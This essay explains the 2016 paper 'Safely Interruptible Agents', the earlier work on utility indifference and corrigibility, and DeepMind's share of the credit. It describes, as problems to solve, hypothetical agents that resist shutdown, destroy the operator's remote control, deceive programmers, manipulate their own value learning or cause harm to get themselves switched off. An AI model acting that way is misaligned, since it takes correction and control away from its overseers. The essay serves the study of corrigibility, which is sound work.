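# The 2016 paper "Safely Interruptible Agents" and how much it owed to DeepMind

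## The off-switch problem, the authors and the question of credit

In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proved in *Safely Interruptible Agents* that a human operator can repeatedly interrupt certain learning programs without teaching them to avoid or seek interruption. Some standard programs already have this property, and at least one other gains it with a small change to how it learns. Orseau worked for Google DeepMind, a commercial laboratory, and Armstrong for a research institute at Oxford University, so it is natural to ask whether academics would have reached the result without the company.

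"Safely Interruptible Agents" deals with reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error to choose the actions that bring them the most reward. Reward is a number the agent receives after each action, under rules its designers wrote. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action, given what it has observed so far. An interruption occurs when an operator's signal replaces the agent's choice of action with one fixed in advance, such as stopping all movement or stepping back from the edge of a cliff.

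### Why an agent may come to resist a stop button

Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes inside or go outside to carry boxes in. The owner cares more about carrying, so the robot gets a reward of 1 for carrying in a box and 0.6 for sorting. Without interruptions, it would learn to go outside. But it rains half the time, and when it rains the operator has to shut the robot down and bring it back in, so it earns nothing for that trip. Over many trips, the average reward for fetching a box falls to about 0.5 (ignoring the time spent walking out), which is less than the reward for sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

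The owner chose sensible rewards and the operator had good reason to step in, but the robot's learning process treats the operator's interventions as one more feature of the task, like a slope or a locked door.

Staying indoors is a mild way of avoiding the stop button. If the robot happened to crush the operator's remote control, it would then get the full reward for its trips in any weather, and it would learn to crush remote controls by the same process that taught it to stay indoors. The robot could also learn the opposite bias. If the operator carried in the box along with the robot, and the robot still got the reward for the box, rain would save it work and it would learn to cause interruptions.

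Deleting the interrupted trips from the robot's training record to fix this can introduce a new bias. If the operator mostly interrupts trips that are going badly, deletion removes those trips from the record, and the robot will overrate going out. In the Future of Humanity Institute's announcement of the paper (2016), Armstrong warned that naive ideas of this sort change an agent's behaviour "in unfortunate ways".

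The same announcement describes cases in which designers would want an agent to disregard its interruptions. Engineers training a Mars rover on Earth may switch it off and return it to its starting place whenever it strays out of bounds. Nobody will do this on Mars, so a rover that has learned to depend on it would be badly prepared. Similarly, an automated delivery vehicle should learn to drive the same way whether or not it is supervised.

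The warehouse robot learns to avoid interruptions only after experiencing them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had earlier argued that a system that can plan ahead would resist being switched off without any such experience. In a lecture in Memphis in March 2008, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he used a chess-playing robot as the example. He defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is. A robot that is off can't play chess, so any action that allows a shutdown must rank very low when judged by chess alone. A sufficiently capable robot will therefore act to prevent anyone from switching it off, whether or not it fears death.

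Eight years later Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reported that audiences had strongly resisted this reasoning. Critics told him that he was anthropomorphising machines, that the point held only for evolved creatures or only for systems built on logic, and that economics does not describe intelligence. He answered that it applies to anything trying to accomplish something, including companies and insect hives. He allowed for odd exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off, but thought them irrelevant to most real systems. The argument does assume, however, that a system can predict the effects of its actions, including its own shutdown. A thermostat has a goal of sorts but does not resist being switched off, because nothing in it represents the possibility of being off.

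The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument a more careful form. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Self-preservation is the first on his list. An agent whose goal extends some way into the future can often do more for that goal if it still exists. Bostrom claimed only that, under a fairly wide range of conditions, agents would care "to some degree" about their survival as a means to their goals. He also disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. People have no drive to file tax returns, for example, but they do it to avoid trouble that would get in the way of their other aims.

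One of his qualifications applies directly to stop buttons. A program that can copy itself may lose little when one machine is switched off, so keeping its goals unchanged could matter more to it than keeping any particular computer running. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow later tested the thesis and found partial support for it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he used decision theory to work out what rational agents would tend to do if their desires were drawn at random, and found a bias towards preserving those desires and towards choices that leave less to chance. Such a bias makes resistance to shutdown more likely, but not certain.

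Orseau and Armstrong cite both Omohundro and Bostrom, and they offer one of their theorems, about an idealised agent that no computer could run, as a counter-example to the worry. But the two robots come to resist the button for different reasons. The warehouse robot avoids it because past interruptions changed its estimates, while the chess robot works out from its goal that the button is bad for chess. A proof about how interruptions affect learning therefore applies more directly to the warehouse robot than to the chess robot.

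Interruptibility has also acquired a broader meaning since 2016. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists it among its principles for AI agents, where it means that human operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. It advises developers to build the shutdown mechanism outside the agent's own reasoning. Orseau and Armstrong assumed a working stop signal and studied what an agent learns from its repeated use. They called an agent safely interruptible if it comes to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again, however often operators interrupt it while it learns.

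### On-policy and off-policy learning

Their solution rests on the distinction between on-policy and off-policy learning, which was already in the textbooks. They cite Sutton and Barto's 1998 textbook for the two algorithms that illustrate it, Q-learning and Sarsa. A learning agent must choose between using the best action it knows and trying others that might turn out better. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, explains that there are therefore, in principle, two policies. The behaviour policy selects the agent's actions, including the experimental ones, and the target policy is the one the agent is learning. In on-policy learning the two are the same, and the agent learns the value of the behaviour it actually follows, including its experiments. In off-policy learning they can differ, and the agent learns the value of the best behaviour while behaving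 differently.

The warehouse robot shows why this matters for interruptions. Suppose it keeps running estimates of how much reward follows from going outside, from carrying a box once there, and from turning back empty-handed. It goes outside, rain begins, and the operator's signal makes it turn back. How should the robot now revise its estimate for going outside?

An on-policy robot revises its estimate for going outside from what it did next, which was to turn back without a reward. After enough rainy days, that estimate falls below its estimate for sorting. An off-policy robot revises its estimate from the next action it currently rates best, which is still to carry a box. The forced retreat changes only its estimate for retreating. When the operator leaves it alone, it goes out for boxes as if the interruptions had never happened. Q-learning is off-policy and Sarsa is on-policy, which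 is why Orseau and Armstrong found Q-learning already safely interruptible but had to alter Sarsa.

This depends on how the operator interrupts the robot. If the operator walks out and picks it up, the interruption changes the robot's environment but not its choice of action, and even an off-policy robot will learn that going outside often brings no reward. Orseau and Armstrong therefore treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, as though the robot had decided to turn back. The operator must also let the robot finish some trips, because it cannot learn the reward for carrying a box if it never carries one.

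According to the robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), on-policy methods are generally simpler and tend to be more reliable, while off-policy methods can be less stable during learning and slower to converge. Engineers accept these drawbacks because an off-policy agent can learn from data that something else produced, such as a human demonstrator or a conventional controller. This advantage has nothing to do with stop buttons. The central tool of the 2016 proof had been openly available for at least eighteen years to anyone who thought of applying it to interruptions.

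### The authors and their institutions

Orseau was a research scientist at Google DeepMind, an artificial intelligence laboratory in London that Google had bought in 2014. Armstrong held the Alexander Tamas Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning at the Future of Humanity Institute, a multidisciplinary group that Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005. He was also a research associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that works on keeping advanced AI systems under their makers' control. The paper lists both his affiliations.

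According to the closing statement of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the university's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute shut on 16 April 2024. The statement includes *Safely Interruptible Agents* in a short list of the institute's key papers on AI safety. The journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, counts the institute among the "quirkiest and most ambitious" academic institutes in the world.

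When MIRI announced the paper in 2016, it introduced Armstrong as its research associate and did not mention Oxford. The Future of Humanity Institute and the university's own notice, *How Oxford and Google DeepMind are making artificial intelligence safer* by Matt Pickles, gave his Oxford fellowship and left out MIRI. All three announcements named Google DeepMind. Such announcements are rather poor evidence of whose help the authors needed, though they do indicate which associations each institution valued.

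### Counterfactual credit

Counterfactual credit is a better measure for this purpose. It is the difference a contributor made compared with what would probably have happened without them. It differs from authorship, because Orseau and Armstrong deserve credit for writing the proof even if a graduate student elsewhere would have produced a similar one a year later. Counterfactual shares also need not add up to 100%, since each man gets full credit if the proof required both of them, and neither gets much if either could have written it alone.

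In the case of DeepMind, the question of credit divides into three, and the answers may well differ.

- Would the result have existed at all? This depends on whether the ingredients were available outside the company, and whether anyone there had reason to combine them.
- Would it have come as early? Here the evidence is how close other researchers were in 2016, and how soon they produced comparable results of their own.
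- Would it have been noticed as widely? Newspapers took up the paper as a story about Google's "big red button", and the same proof from two university departments might have drawn far fewer readers.

A famous company might make no difference to whether a theorem is ever proved, yet bring the proof forward by a year or two and account for most of its readership. Nobody else would have written "Safely Interruptible Agents" word for word, so the question is whether somebody would have reached the same result, by showing that repeated interruption need not distort what an agent learns and identifying off-policy learning as a reason.

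It is quite possible that Orseau was essential to the paper and DeepMind was not. Without DeepMind, he would still have been a researcher with the same abilities, perhaps at a university. He already had a record in the relevant theory. The paper's references include a study of idealised agents that he published with Mark Ring in 2011 and another that he published alone in 2013. Without Orseau, Armstrong would still have had his own earlier work on the problem, but he would have needed a different collaborator, from DeepMind or elsewhere.

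Armstrong and Orseau's 2016 remarks about each other were more about people than companies. Armstrong called Orseau "a brilliant researcher", and Orseau described Armstrong's creativity, critical thinking and technical skill as essential to the work. Armstrong did praise DeepMind's standing in the field, but neither man mentioned computing power or data from the company, and a mathematical proof of this kind needs little of either. An employer can supply a salary, time, colleagues to talk to and a well-known name. It can also influence what a researcher works on, and here Orseau's contribution is hardest to separate from DeepMind's. If he turned to interruptions because DeepMind wanted research on safety, rather than because of an interest he already had, then part of what looks like his contribution belongs to the company.

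## Utility indifference and corrigibility, 2010 to 2015

Armstrong had been working on the off-switch problem for about six years, first alone and then with researchers at MIRI, when he and Orseau wrote *Safely Interruptible Agents*. He began with *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), a five-page technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute. Arbital's online reference article of the same name describes it as the first proposed solution to the shutdown problem, which is to design a useful agent that shuts down when told to and does not try to prevent or cause the order. According to the article, the proposal failed but gave later researchers a precise problem to work on.

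### The AI and the detonator

Armstrong starts from an AI whose motives nobody fully understands. A person sits in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the AI at the slightest hint of defection. This protects less than it seems to, because an AI that knows about the detonator will first take control of it, the explosives, or the person.

He proposed making the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off, without changing anything else about it. This would not make the AI behave any better, but if it decided to defect, it would probably leave the explosives armed, since disarming them would add a step that could go wrong and gain it nothing.

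A utility function gives every possible outcome a number. The agents in this literature choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by the probability of each outcome. The simplest way to get indifference would be to give destruction the same number as a successful defection, but the engineers would have to know the number for defection, and if they knew that, they could just set it to zero or minus infinity. Armstrong wanted a method that would work on a utility function too complicated for people to understand.

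He therefore tied the indifference to one physical event, X, with two possible results, such as a quantum measurement. The engineers wire the explosives to go off if X comes out as 1, and they choose a measurement that almost always comes out as 1. Then they adjust the AI's utility function with respect to X alone.

The adjustment works on groups of possible worlds. Take all the worlds that share the same history up to the moment of X, and call the group E. In some of them, E1, X comes out as 1 and the explosives go off. In the rest, E0, it comes out as 0 and the AI survives. Let u be the AI's original utility function, and let U(E1) and U(E0) be the utility it would expect if it were certain of ending up in E1 or in E0. The new utility function, v, equals u everywhere except in E1, where

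v = u − U(E1) + U(E0).

The proof of indifference is short. The average of u over E1 is U(E1), so the average of v there is U(E1) − U(E1) + U(E0) = U(E0). In E0, v is the same as u, so its average is also U(E0). The AI therefore expects the same utility whichever way X comes out, so until X happens, the odds of X make no difference to its decisions.

Suppose the AI's utility is 10 if it keeps running and 2 if the explosives go off, and the chance of an explosion is 99%. Under its original utility function, its expected utility is 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 2, or 2.08. If disabling the explosives lowers its utility by 1, doing so raises its expected utility to 9, so the AI would disable them. Armstrong's correction adds 10 − 2 = 8 to the AI's utility in worlds with an explosion. Its expected utility is then 10 whether the chance of an explosion is 99%, 50% or 1%. Disabling the explosives would now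 reduce its expected utility to 9, and so would setting them off if that also lowered its utility by 1.

Such an AI behaves as if it thought the explosion impossible, although it knows the true odds. In a later paper, *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015), Armstrong used the example of an OFF button instead of explosives to explain why he didn't simply give the AI a false belief. The belief that nobody will ever push the button is hard to define in terms a machine can use, and planting falsehoods in a potential superintelligence could have unpredictable effects. A random event on the wire from the button, which either lets the signal through or blocks it, is much easier to define.

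He also pointed out that indifference achieves little by itself. The AI has no reason to protect the button either, and may dismantle it if it needs the raw materials. Operators would have to combine indifference with other measures.

The same trick could be applied to an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions but might word its answers to manipulate the people who read them. Engineers could pass each answer through a process with a tiny chance of erasing it, then reset the oracle's utility so that it places equal value on worlds where people read the answer and worlds where the answer is erased. The oracle would then gain nothing from influencing its readers.

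### Armstrong's own warnings

Armstrong preferred a quantum measurement to an ordinary coin toss because its probability stays fixed. If the AI worked out beforehand that X would certainly be 1, the worlds in E0 would all have zero probability. The correction requires an average over those worlds, so the program would have to divide zero by zero and might fail.

A harder practical problem is sorting every possible world into the right group. People are unlikely to manage it. The AI would be much better at it, but letting it do the sorting could be dangerous, since it would be improving both itself and its view of the world. Armstrong offered some reassurance with a further proof that the sorting can start coarse and become finer without spoiling the earlier calculations. The engineers can also check the results, because the averages with and without the explosion should match in any group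 of worlds they can distinguish.

His last worry was self-improvement. An AI that can rewrite its own utility function might remove the correction. Armstrong thought it would normally replace one indifferent utility function with another, unless it had a special reason not to, such as an enemy who had sworn to blow up every AI with the correction installed. But he did not claim to have proved this. The AI might also keep the correction but bypass it, for instance by raising the value it places on defecting in worlds where X never happens.

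The proof is sound for an AI if engineers can find its utility function, edit it and keep it in place, but the report does not explain how to build such an AI.

### Criteria for a shutdown button

Armstrong returned to the problem with Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky, all of MIRI. Their 2015 workshop paper, *Corrigibility*, introduced the term for an agent's disposition to cooperate with its makers' attempts to correct it or shut it down. They wrote that a corrigible agent tolerates these attempts, preferably helps with them, and does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the agent tends to repair it or at least report the damage. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it when it rewrites itself or builds other agents.

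"Corrigibility" (2015) rejects two easy answers to the problem of making an agent accept correction. One is to make the agent uncertain about its goals, which is not enough. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and plan to stop it, if necessary, by telling it they are dissatisfied. The agent might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and want to find out, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them.

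Penalties for deception or for blocking the button do not work either, because an agent with a motive to deceive will look for deceptions the penalty does not cover. Soares and colleagues compare this to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element. They wanted an agent with no incentive to resist.

To make the problem manageable, they considered only a shutdown button and set out five criteria for the agent's utility function:

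- It gives the agent reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
- It gives the agent no reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
- It gives the agent no reason to press the button itself, or to get someone else to press it.
- It gives the agent reason to build other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
- Otherwise, it has the agent pursue its normal goals.

They knew of no utility function that met all five.

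### Why the proposed utility functions failed

In their model, the agent acts, the programmers press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The difficulty is in combining two utility functions: a normal one, which is the programmers' first and possibly faulty attempt to state what they want, and a shutdown one, which rewards the agent for shutting down.

The obvious way to combine the two utility functions is to use the normal one if nobody presses the button and the shutdown one if somebody does. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will give up some utility to prevent a press if the reward for shutting down is too low, and to cause one if it is too high.

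Suppose the agent expects a reward of 10 from its normal work, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the shutdown button. Deceiving them would cut that chance to 10% but reduce the reward from normal work to 9. The deception is worthwhile if the reward for shutting down is below 7.75. If the agent could instead raise the chance to 90% by alarming the programmers, with the same loss of reward from normal work, that would be worthwhile if the shutdown reward were above 10.25. In that case, an agent that could not reach its own button might deliberately cause harm to make the programmers press it.

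A reward between 7.75 and 10.25 would be safe in this example, but the range shrinks as manipulation takes less utility. If it takes 0.1 instead of 1, the reward has to lie between about 9.8 and 10.0. As that amount approaches zero, the reward must match what the agent expects from continuing to run, which the programmers may not know and which will change. An agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery can do much more by continuing to run, so it has a reason to protect itself. After a heavy loss, it would have a reason to get itself shut down.

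Armstrong's correction deals with this because it changes as the agent's prospects change. Soares and colleagues adapted it by adding an adjustment to the shutdown utility. The adjustment equals the utility the agent would expect from its normal goals if nobody pressed the button, minus the utility it would expect from the shutdown function if somebody did. They prove that this agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it will not give up any utility to change the odds of a press. Until someone presses the button, it acts exactly like an agent with the normal utility function that believes nobody will.

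That last property causes a new problem, which the authors illustrate with a construction project. The agent is about to write the software that will control some heavy machinery. It can make the machines halt safely when someone presses the shutdown button, or save a little effort by leaving this out. Suppose the safe software is worth 9.99 in normal operation and 0 after a shutdown. The careless software is worth 10 in normal operation and −1,000 after a shutdown, because the machines keep running.

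The adjustment for the safe software is 9.99 − 0, or 9.99. For the careless software it is 10 − (−1,000), or 1,010, which cancels the harm. The agent therefore expects 9.99 from the safe software and 10 from the careless software, whether or not anyone presses the button. It chooses the careless software to gain 0.01, and the authors prove that it would do so however small the gain and however great the harm. For the same reason, it would make no effort to preserve its shutdown behaviour when rewriting its code.

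Arbital credits Yudkowsky and Fallenstein with this objection and traces it to the minus sign in front of the shutdown utility, which gives the AI a bigger bonus for a worse shutdown. Soares and colleagues wrote that Armstrong's own version of indifference avoided the problem, but Arbital considers his 2010 proposal flawed because of it. Arbital seems to be right about the 2010 formula, because if the AI does something beforehand that would make its shutdown worse, U(E1) also falls and the correction rises to match. In his 2015 paper, Armstrong acknowledged that an agent might not preserve the machinery for changing its values, or might build other agents without it, though he hoped a small change could fix this.

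Soares and colleagues illustrate another failure with a coin toss. The agent gets 10 if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it merely watches. But it can also build a mechanical arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent expects 10 if the button isn't pressed. The adjustment makes it expect 10 if the arm presses the button, too. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm has no effect on how the coin lands.

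In more serious cases, an agent might commit itself to destructive acts whenever things went badly, so that its programmers would shut it down. It might also try to change programmers who were likely to shut it down after what it regarded as good news.

The 2010 formula would not reward the mechanical arm, because it compares only worlds with the same history up to X. If the coin has already landed tails, the correction gives a shutdown the same value as surviving after tails, which is zero. Soares and colleagues still objected that Armstrong's version makes an agent act as if it held false beliefs, and so take bad gambles. For example, an AI that acts as if the explosives can't go off won't prepare for an explosion.

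Other ways of combining the two utility functions had similar problems. Arbital describes one that treats the chance of a press as fixed at 25%, whatever the agent does. Suppose an asteroid is 99% likely to hit the Earth. The agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it only if the asteroid hits. In the worlds without a press, the asteroid has missed, and the agent gives those worlds a fixed weight of 75%. It therefore acts as if its commitment had made the asteroid likely to miss.

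Soares and colleagues thought that a different kind of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the problem with the coin. They were less hopeful about the machinery, because compensating the agent for shutdown is central to how indifference works. They also doubted whether anyone could define shutdown properly. An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it stopped all its machines at once, but having to take down everything it had built first would keep parts of it active for days. They concluded that even this small part of corrigibility remained "wide open", and that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation altogether. Academic philosophers later took up the shutdown problem in their own terms.

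### Agents that learn their values

Armstrong's other 2015 paper, written for the same workshop, is about agents that learn their values from people. Such an agent already has some values when it starts to learn new ones, so it may try to influence what people teach it. For example, it could ask people questions when they are tired, or phrase the questions to get the answers it prefers.

His main example is called Cake or Death, after an Eddie Izzard sketch. An agent gives even odds to two theories of what is good, baking cakes and killing people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which theory is correct. If it does not ask, it will cause three deaths, which are worth 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 by its present values. If it asks, it will either bake one cake, worth 0.5 by the same values, or cause three deaths, worth 1.5, depending on the answer. The average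 is 1, so it prefers not to ask.

The agent's mistake was to judge its future actions by its present values, but correcting this is not enough. Suppose the agent judges its later actions by its later values but already knows that the answer will be "cake". Asking is then worth 1, for one cake, while staying ignorant is still worth 1.5.

Armstrong's remedy was a rule he called "conservation of expected ethics". Whatever the agent does, its present values must equal the average of the values it expects to have later. An agent that knows it will come to favour cake must therefore favour cake now. He found that the rule must also hold given any particular fact, because otherwise an agent could still gain by avoiding a statement such as "the moral option is the hard one". But he admitted he did not know how to build an agent that followed it.

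He did offer a cruder design based on utility indifference, which he had explained earlier in a forum post, *Proper value learning through indifference*, with an analogy to charity. Suppose you give £10 a day to the Against Malaria Foundation and think a donation to Oxfam is a tenth as valuable. Someone who wants you to switch to Oxfam can offer to give £9 a day to the malaria charity if you do. You value your £10 to Oxfam as much as £1 to the malaria charity, so together with the £9, the outcome is as good to you as before.

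When the agent's utility function changes from u to v, Armstrong's design compensates the agent with utility equal to what it would have expected under u if there had been no change, minus what it expects under v after the change. If those figures are 10 and 4, the agent gets 6 in compensation and still expects 10 overall. The post's first formula subtracted the wrong expectation. Under that formula, if v was u minus 10, the change would not alter the agent's behaviour but would leave it with 10 less utility, so the agent would resist the change.

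With the correct formula, the agent pursues u alone until the change and v alone afterwards. This can be wasteful. Suppose the agent can gain 3 under u by acting now or 5 by acting later, and it knows its values will have changed by then. It will wait for the 5, but will no longer want it when the time comes. It will also sacrifice anything it may value in future for a tiny gain now. Armstrong regarded that as a necessary, though possibly undesirable, feature of indifference.

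One reader of the forum post objected that a saboteur could change such an agent's values as easily as its makers could. The reply was that the agent would accept only changes made in the way its program specified and resist any others. Armstrong himself pointed out in *Double corrigibility*, in April 2016, that an agent expecting a change of values could gain by distorting its own estimates, since the compensation depends on them. In a later post, *Learning values versus indifference*, he added that an indifferent agent is also indifferent to the process of learning its values, so it has no motive to preserve that process.

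### What was missing in 2015

Neither of the 2015 papers has a DeepMind author. In his own paper, Armstrong thanked seventeen people, including his three MIRI co-authors and Bostrom, but not Orseau. So this small group had already defined the problem, proposed a formal method and found many of the method's faults without DeepMind.

The earlier work on utility indifference and corrigibility assumed an agent that already has a utility function and can calculate what to expect with and without a shutdown. The warehouse robot starts with neither, and has only estimates of reward that interruptions can distort. Even Armstrong's paper on learning agents concerns what an agent learns to value, and barely addresses how it learns from experience which actions bring reward. Correcting the utility function does not determine what the robot should conclude about going outside when rain has cut a trip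 short.

Orseau and Armstrong described Armstrong's 2015 work as a "first stab" at their problem, and said its compensatory rewards were meant to remove the bias from a single interruption. Their own method left the rewards unchanged and had the operator override the agent's actions. MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) called this "a new angle of attack" on corrigibility.

Armstrong later found a close connection between the two approaches. In *Indifference and compensatory rewards* (Armstrong, 2017), he defined the compensation an agent needs as the difference between the reward it expects before a change and the reward it expects afterward. For an off-policy agent that difference is zero, because an interruption changes neither its reward function nor the reward it expects. Later that year Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), at Oxford and the Australian National University,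 described a family of such techniques for reward-based agents in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*.

The connection looks simple in hindsight, but Armstrong published it eight months after *Safely Interruptible Agents* was announced. Neither of his 2015 papers mentions off-policy learning.

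## What the 2016 paper defines and proves

The 2016 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence accepted Orseau and Armstrong's paper on 6 May, after peer review. The paper takes up ten pages of the proceedings, most of them proofs. The proofs depend on where the paper places an interruption in the mathematics.

Reinforcement learning theory divides the world into an agent, which chooses actions, and an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The agent's task is to learn how its environment responds, so if interruptions were part of the environment, a good agent would also learn about the operator who interrupts it.

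Orseau and Armstrong therefore treat an interruption as a policy imposed on the agent, which they present as solving half of the problem. The other half is that an agent also learns from its own behaviour, and with some learning rules the interruption will affect what it learns.

### The interruption scheme

An interruption scheme has three parts, which designers choose in advance:

- The initiation function, I, takes everything the agent has done and observed so far and returns a number between 0 and 1. It might return 1 when the robot recognises that it is on the edge of a cliff, or when it receives a signal from the operator's remote control.
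- The sequence θ gives a number between 0 and 1 for every time step. It limits the probability that an interruption goes ahead.
- The interruption policy, πINT, chooses the agent's actions during an interruption. It might stop all movement or make the robot step back from the cliff.

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the simplest case. The agent observes a button, and I is 1 if the button is pushed and 0 if it is released.

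An operator called INT (in the mathematical sense of a rule that turns one policy into another) combines the three parts. Applied to a policy π, it gives

INT(π) = θ · I · πINT + (1 − θ · I) · π.

If someone is pressing the button and θ is 0.9, the agent follows the interruption policy with probability 0.9 and its own policy, which the paper calls the base policy, with probability 0.1. If nobody is pressing the button, it always follows its own policy.

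θ is the probability that the agent complies once somebody has pressed the button, not the probability that somebody presses it. Orseau and Armstrong stress that both I and θ belong to the agent and not to its environment. They also say that the aim is to allow interruptions only in the ways the agent's designers specified, not by anyone at any time.

The agent sometimes ignores its stop button so that it can explore, just as the warehouse robot has to finish some trips to learn what they are worth. θ therefore starts below 1 and rises towards 1 as the agent learns.

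### What the agent should learn

"Safely Interruptible Agents" measures a policy by its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. A reward k steps away counts γᵏ times as much as a reward now, where γ is a fixed number below 1.

Orseau and Armstrong distinguish two candidates for the best policy. The one they call optimal earns the most if nobody ever interrupts the agent, and the one they call int-optimal earns the most given that interruptions will happen. They use a two-state example to show that preferring the int-optimal policy leads to trouble, though an engineer would normally prefer it because it does better in the world as it is.

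Let γ be 0.5. In the first state, the agent can take action b, which gives a reward of 0.9 and leaves it in that state, or action a, which gives a reward of 1 and moves it to the second state. In the second state, action a also gives a reward of 1, but an interruption forces the agent to take action b, which gives a reward of 0.

Without interruptions, the agent should always take action a, which is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2. Now suppose that θ has reached 0.5 and the operator always tries to interrupt the agent in the second state. The agent can expect at most 0.5 from its second step. Even if it earned the full reward on every later step, always choosing a would be worth no more than

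1 + (0.5 × 0.5) + 0.5 = 1.75.

Always choosing b in the first state is worth 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 + … = 1.8. An agent that plans around interruption will therefore stay in the first state forever to avoid the only state where anyone can interrupt it, just as the warehouse robot stays indoors sorting boxes because it rains outside.

Measured against the reward it could get without interruptions, this agent loses a constant 0.2 per step. No choice of θ avoids this loss, because θ must approach 1 and so eventually stays above 0.5. The int-optimal policy is therefore not safely interruptible in general.

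In the exact definition of safe interruptibility, an agent runs for t steps with interruptions, and then the interruptions stop for good. The definition compares how much the optimal policy would earn from that point with how much the agent's own policy would earn. The agent's policy is safely interruptible in the strong sense if the gap between these amounts shrinks to zero as t increases, and in the weak sense if the average gap over all the steps so far shrinks to zero.

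This must be possible for every initiation function and every interruption policy, with some sequence θ that rises to 1. The operator can therefore interrupt the agent for bad reasons, or make it do foolish things, without harming what it learns in the long run. El Mhamdi and colleagues compare this to learning under constant interruption "in the worst possible manner".

An agent that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again has nothing to gain by preventing or causing an interruption. The definition therefore applies to an agent's resistance to a button, although it mentions neither buttons nor resistance. If crushing the operator's remote control takes the robot a few seconds and earns it nothing, the optimal policy leaves the remote control alone.

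### Deleting the interrupted episodes

In a footnote, Orseau and Armstrong reject deleting interrupted episodes, such as the warehouse robot's rainy trips, from the training record. They cite an example Armstrong had worked out separately.

In Armstrong's example, each episode starts with a choice between a and b. Choosing b leads to a state worth 1/2, so b is worth γ/2 at the start. Choosing a leads to a state from which some episodes turn out well and yield 2/3, while others turn out badly. That state is worth 1/3 on average, so a is worth γ/3, and the agent should choose b.

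If the operator interrupts every episode that takes the bad turn and the engineers delete those episodes, the only remaining episodes that began with a are the good ones. The agent then estimates that the state after a is worth 2/3, which makes its estimate for a 2γ/3, more than the γ/2 for b. With a γ of 0.9, the estimate for a rises from 0.3 to 0.6, above the 0.45 for b. The agent switches to a, the worse action, which makes interruptions more frequent.

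Letting a few of the bad episodes run to the end doesn't necessarily help. If the operator interrupts them with a constant probability close to 1, the agent still visits every state as often as it needs to, but the record contains too few bad episodes to correct its estimate.

Giving the surviving episodes different weights could make up for the missing ones, but this approach needs its own guarantees. Off-policy Monte Carlo methods, which learn from the total rewards of complete episodes, do something similar. Armstrong's *Off-policy Monte Carlo agents with variable behaviour policies* shows that such an agent reaches the correct values under certain conditions, but can otherwise fail to reach them even if it generates every possible episode infinitely often.

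### Q-learning, Sarsa and the repair

Q-learning and Sarsa learn after each step instead of waiting for the end of an episode. Both keep a table of estimates, Q(s, a), of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. When an action earns reward r and leads to a new state s′, the agent moves the old estimate a fraction α, the learning rate, of the way towards a new figure.

| Algorithm | Revised estimate Q(s, a) | Next action a′ in the formula |
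|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)] | The action with the highest estimate in s′ |
| Sarsa | (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)] | The action the agent actually takes in s′ |
| Safe Sarsa | (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)] | An action drawn from the agent's own policy in s′, whether or not it takes it |

Suppose the warehouse robot's estimate is 0.9 for going outside, 1 for carrying a box once there, and 0 for turning back. Going outside earns no reward in itself. Let α be 0.1 and γ be 0.9. The robot goes out, it starts to rain, and the operator's signal makes it turn back.

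Q-learning revises the estimate for going outside to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 1), which is still 0.9. Sarsa revises it to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 0), or 0.81. If it rains on half of the robot's trips, the Sarsa estimate will eventually hover around 0.45, below the 0.6 for sorting boxes, and the robot will stay indoors.

Orseau and Armstrong fix this by changing one term. When the operator interrupts the robot, Safe Sarsa ignores the forced action and draws another from the robot's own policy, only for the calculation. That policy nearly always chooses to carry a box, so the estimate stays close to 0.9.

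El Mhamdi and colleagues explain the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa in terms of θ. Q-learning uses only the reward and the next state, which do not depend on θ once the state and the action are given. Sarsa also uses the next action, whose probability does depend on θ.

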